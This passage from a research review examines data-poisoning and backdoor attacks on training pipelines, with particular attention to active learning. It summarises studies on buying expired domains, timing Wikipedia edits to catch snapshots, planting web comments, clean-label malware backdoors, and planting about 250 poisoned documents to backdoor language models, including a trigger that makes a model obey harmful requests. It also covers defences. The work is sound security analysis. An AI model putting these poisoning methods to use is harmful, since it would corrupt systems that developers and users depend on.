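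"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker who spent $60 a year on expired domains could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of about 100,000 celebrity photographs. Old datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of another collection, COYO-700M, on the day it was released.

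To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the one picture they had targeted in 60% of trials, but this attack was not a backdoor because it had no trigger.

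Like an outsider who adds to an unlabeled pool, this attacker controls the images but not the captions. However, each caption describes the original image, so it may be false after a swap. An active learning project that stored only web addresses would have the same weakness, because the training program might later download a different image from the one annotators labeled. The attacker could then combine a trigger with a false label without any access to the annotators. Saving a copy of each image before labeling prevents this.

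An attacker's share of a particular pool can differ greatly from their share of the whole dataset. If a developer drew 10,000 images at random from LAION-400M, an attacker who had spent $1,000 would control about 5 of them, a tenth of the number in the earlier example. If the developer wanted only pictures of dogs, an attacker who had bought domains that once hosted dog pictures might control far more.

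The second method in the study uses temporary edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy each one. An edit made shortly before the program copies the article has a good chance of staying in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

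From 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These shares, unlike those for the expired domains, exceed what most simulated attacks assume. But the researchers made no edits, and their estimate ignores bans on abusive accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit. They thought an attacker was unlikely to reach such high shares.

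An attacker can also post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. When they inserted their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

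Chance that a poisoned page is included = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages and post comments on the roughly 6,500 that had comment sections. The researchers worked with saved pages to avoid harming real websites, some of which would block automated comments. In active learning, the calculation would need a fourth factor, the selection rate.

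Developers can now block some of these attacks. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets began to include a digital fingerprint of each image, which lets a program detect any change. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these fingerprints. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes, and websites often resize or re-save their images. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

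For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so volunteers could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem.

### Malware that anyone can submit

Companies that make malware detectors need millions of example files, including harmless ones. Many get them from shared platforms like the one in NIST's example, where anyone can upload a file and several antivirus programs label it.

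*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) presents a clean-label backdoor for this arrangement. The attacker uploads harmless programs that share a particular combination of properties, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. The new detector learns to treat the combination as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then builds the same combination into malware.

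The researchers tested this on a public dataset with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. They first assumed the attacker knew the model and the data and could set any property of a file. When 1% of the files were poisoned, a trigger made of 8 of the 2,351 properties hid more than 97% of the malware a clean detector would have caught. At 0.25%, it still hid more than half.

An outsider would do less well. The researchers' tool could control only 17 properties in a working Windows program. A trigger limited to these properties and prepared on a substitute model hid about 45% of the malware from one type of detector and 43% from another. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data, the trigger hid about 11% of the malware with 1% of the training files poisoned, and about 40% with 4% poisoned.

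A rate of 1% meant 6,000 files in this test, but Severi and colleagues note that commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of files. One percent of 10 million is 100,000 files, or about 270 a day if an attacker uploads them over a year. That might not stand out at a company that receives as many files as McAfee.

None of these files went through an acquisition function, but researchers have built several Android malware detectors that use active learning, because new apps appear faster than experts can label them. *CITADEL* (2025) puts the number of new malicious Android apps at nearly 300,000 a month. *ActDroid* (2024) reports needing up to 76% less labeled data. The detector in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) reached its target accuracy with 50 labels a month, compared with 400 for the best earlier method. That detector's strongest competitor was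 usually a linear support vector machine with uncertainty sampling, the same combination that David J. Miller and colleagues had attacked using handwritten digits. These detectors are research systems tested on past data, not commercial products.

A small monthly labeling budget gives each planted app more influence. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) simulated detectors that request labels each month for the 400 apps they are least sure about, which is about 8.5% of the dataset's monthly average of about 4,700. An attacker who supplied 0.5% of a month's apps would have about 23. If the acquisition function picked them all, they would make up about 6% of the labeled batch. Herzog and colleagues update their own detector each month on only the 400 new labels, so older clean data would not dilute the planted apps.

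Their work was about evasion, not backdoors. In evasion, an attacker hides malware by adding harmless code to it. They designed the detector so that adding something to an app can never lower its malware score. The same design should stop a backdoor that hides malware by adding a trigger to it. An attacker might still poison the training data to make the detector less accurate overall.

Outsiders may also have more influence over malware labels than Severi and colleagues assumed. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes files designed to make antivirus software mislabel them. Its experiments took labels either from Microsoft Defender or from a group of 13 antivirus programs, where a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed. Under that rule, an attacker has to fool all 13 programs to get malware labeled harmless, but only one to get a harmless file labeled malicious.

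Some poisoned files can be filtered out before training. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) studied an attack that makes a detector miss more malware in general. A filter made of several models of the same type caught up to 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept most of the legitimate ones. A clean-label backdoor may be harder to filter, because harmless programs vary so much that Severi and colleagues' poisoned files could blend in with them.

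### Spam reports and other real attacks

The clearest account of real attackers trying to corrupt training data concerns Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Google's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say what share of the reports came from spammers or whether any attempt succeeded.

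Unlike an outsider who only adds to a pool, these spammers could both send messages and label them, given enough Gmail accounts. Huang and colleagues had seen this danger in web-based mail. Spammers attacked Gmail's filter but, as far as Mason knew, not SpamBayes, perhaps because a change to Gmail's filter could affect a vast number of inboxes.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, which would also slow an attacker planting items in a pool. Bursztein also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of carefully chosen examples. These checks would probably miss a backdoor unless some of the test examples contained the trigger.

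In the same account, Bursztein describes busy black markets for user accounts and internet addresses, and services that let criminals test a malicious file against all antivirus programs before using it. These make some of the obstacles to a query-based attack look smaller. For example, an attacker who needed dozens or hundreds of user accounts to carry out Double-Cross could buy them.

More recent campaigns have targeted language models. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russia websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. Chatbots can find sites through live web searches, so the citations do not show that the propaganda changed any model during training.

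Some people also poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use the program Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI models to learn from. Companies filter their data, which makes the largest models difficult to poison. TechRadar suggests systems in hospitals, banks and government may be easier targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Developers may well use active learning for such systems, since expert labels are expensive.

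Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already used the expired-domain attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In one dataset they found a single match, whose owner was holding the domain for resale and answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains that had at least one changed image.

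None of these cases involves a system known to use active learning, and none of the attackers is known to have planted a trigger. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim might never notice a backdoor, and a company that did notice might not disclose it. But many pools that outsiders can write to may never attract an attacker, because nobody would gain much from a backdoor in the finished model.

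### Share of the data or number of items

Studies that simulate attacks usually measure poison as a share of the data, but in some settings the number of poisoned items matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

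The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

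They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues tested whether a different kind of poison would survive it, using comments that praised one company over a competitor. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model preferred the praised company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training, the rates were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one.

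An attacker who planted 250 items in an active learning pool could not count on the same result. Souly and colleagues trained on all of their poisoned documents, but an acquisition function might pick only a few of the planted items. Each of their documents also contained the trigger and the response the attacker wanted, whereas an outsider who adds images to a pool cannot set the labels.

The number needed also depends on the task. The image backdoors in Zhi et al. and Chen et al. worked at least some of the time with about 50 poisoned images, so 250 is not a minimum for backdoors in general.

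If backdoor attacks on image classifiers also depend more on the number of poisoned items than on their share of the data, a large pool would protect a developer mainly under random selection. Suppose an attacker plants 250 items and the developer labels 1,000 items from the pool. Random selection would pick about 25 of the planted items from a pool of 10,000, but usually none from a pool of 1 million. An acquisition function that ranked the planted items near the top could still pick most of them from the larger pool, although that pool would also contain many more naturally difficult items that could rank above them.

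### What practitioners report about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI, 201 of whom answered every question. About half already had models in use. Respondents were asked what outsiders could reach, and their answers can be used to estimate how many of these systems would be open to different attacks.

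| What outsiders could reach | Share of respondents | Number of people | Attack this might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 18 | Poisoning in general |
| Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% | 13 | A backdoor |
| Training data, inputs and outputs | 4.4% | 12 | Double-Cross |
| All of these and the model's parameters | 1.8% | 5 | ALA |

Query limits would rule out some of the systems in the third row. Across the whole survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, about 16% set no limit, and 1.1% set a limit above 100,000. Double-Cross used up to 520,000 queries, which at most about one in six of the surveyed systems would have allowed, including systems whose training data outsiders could not add to.

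Other answers suggest that attackers have more opportunities than the table implies. A company can keep its training data private and still collect it from public places. Among respondents who said outsiders could not reach their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned someone else's models. If such a model is public and the developer leaves most of it unchanged, an attacker may know the feature extractor, which was all that Müller and Böttinger's attacker needed.

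Grosse and colleagues criticize backdoor research for giving attackers too much data. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only about a tenth of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, although a larger group took more. Attacks on active learning mostly stay at or below 5%, so this criticism applies less to them. But even where half of a company's data is public, one attacker may be able to write only a tiny part of it.

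The figures on access are rough. The survey asked whether outsiders could access the training data, and some respondents may have taken this to mean reading it rather than adding to it. A result of 6.6% from a random sample of 271 people would be consistent with a true figure between about 4% and 10%, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Respondents may also be unaware of some ways into their own systems. Grosse and colleagues do not report separate results for active learning projects, whose pools may be easier to reach than other training data if they keep adding data from users.
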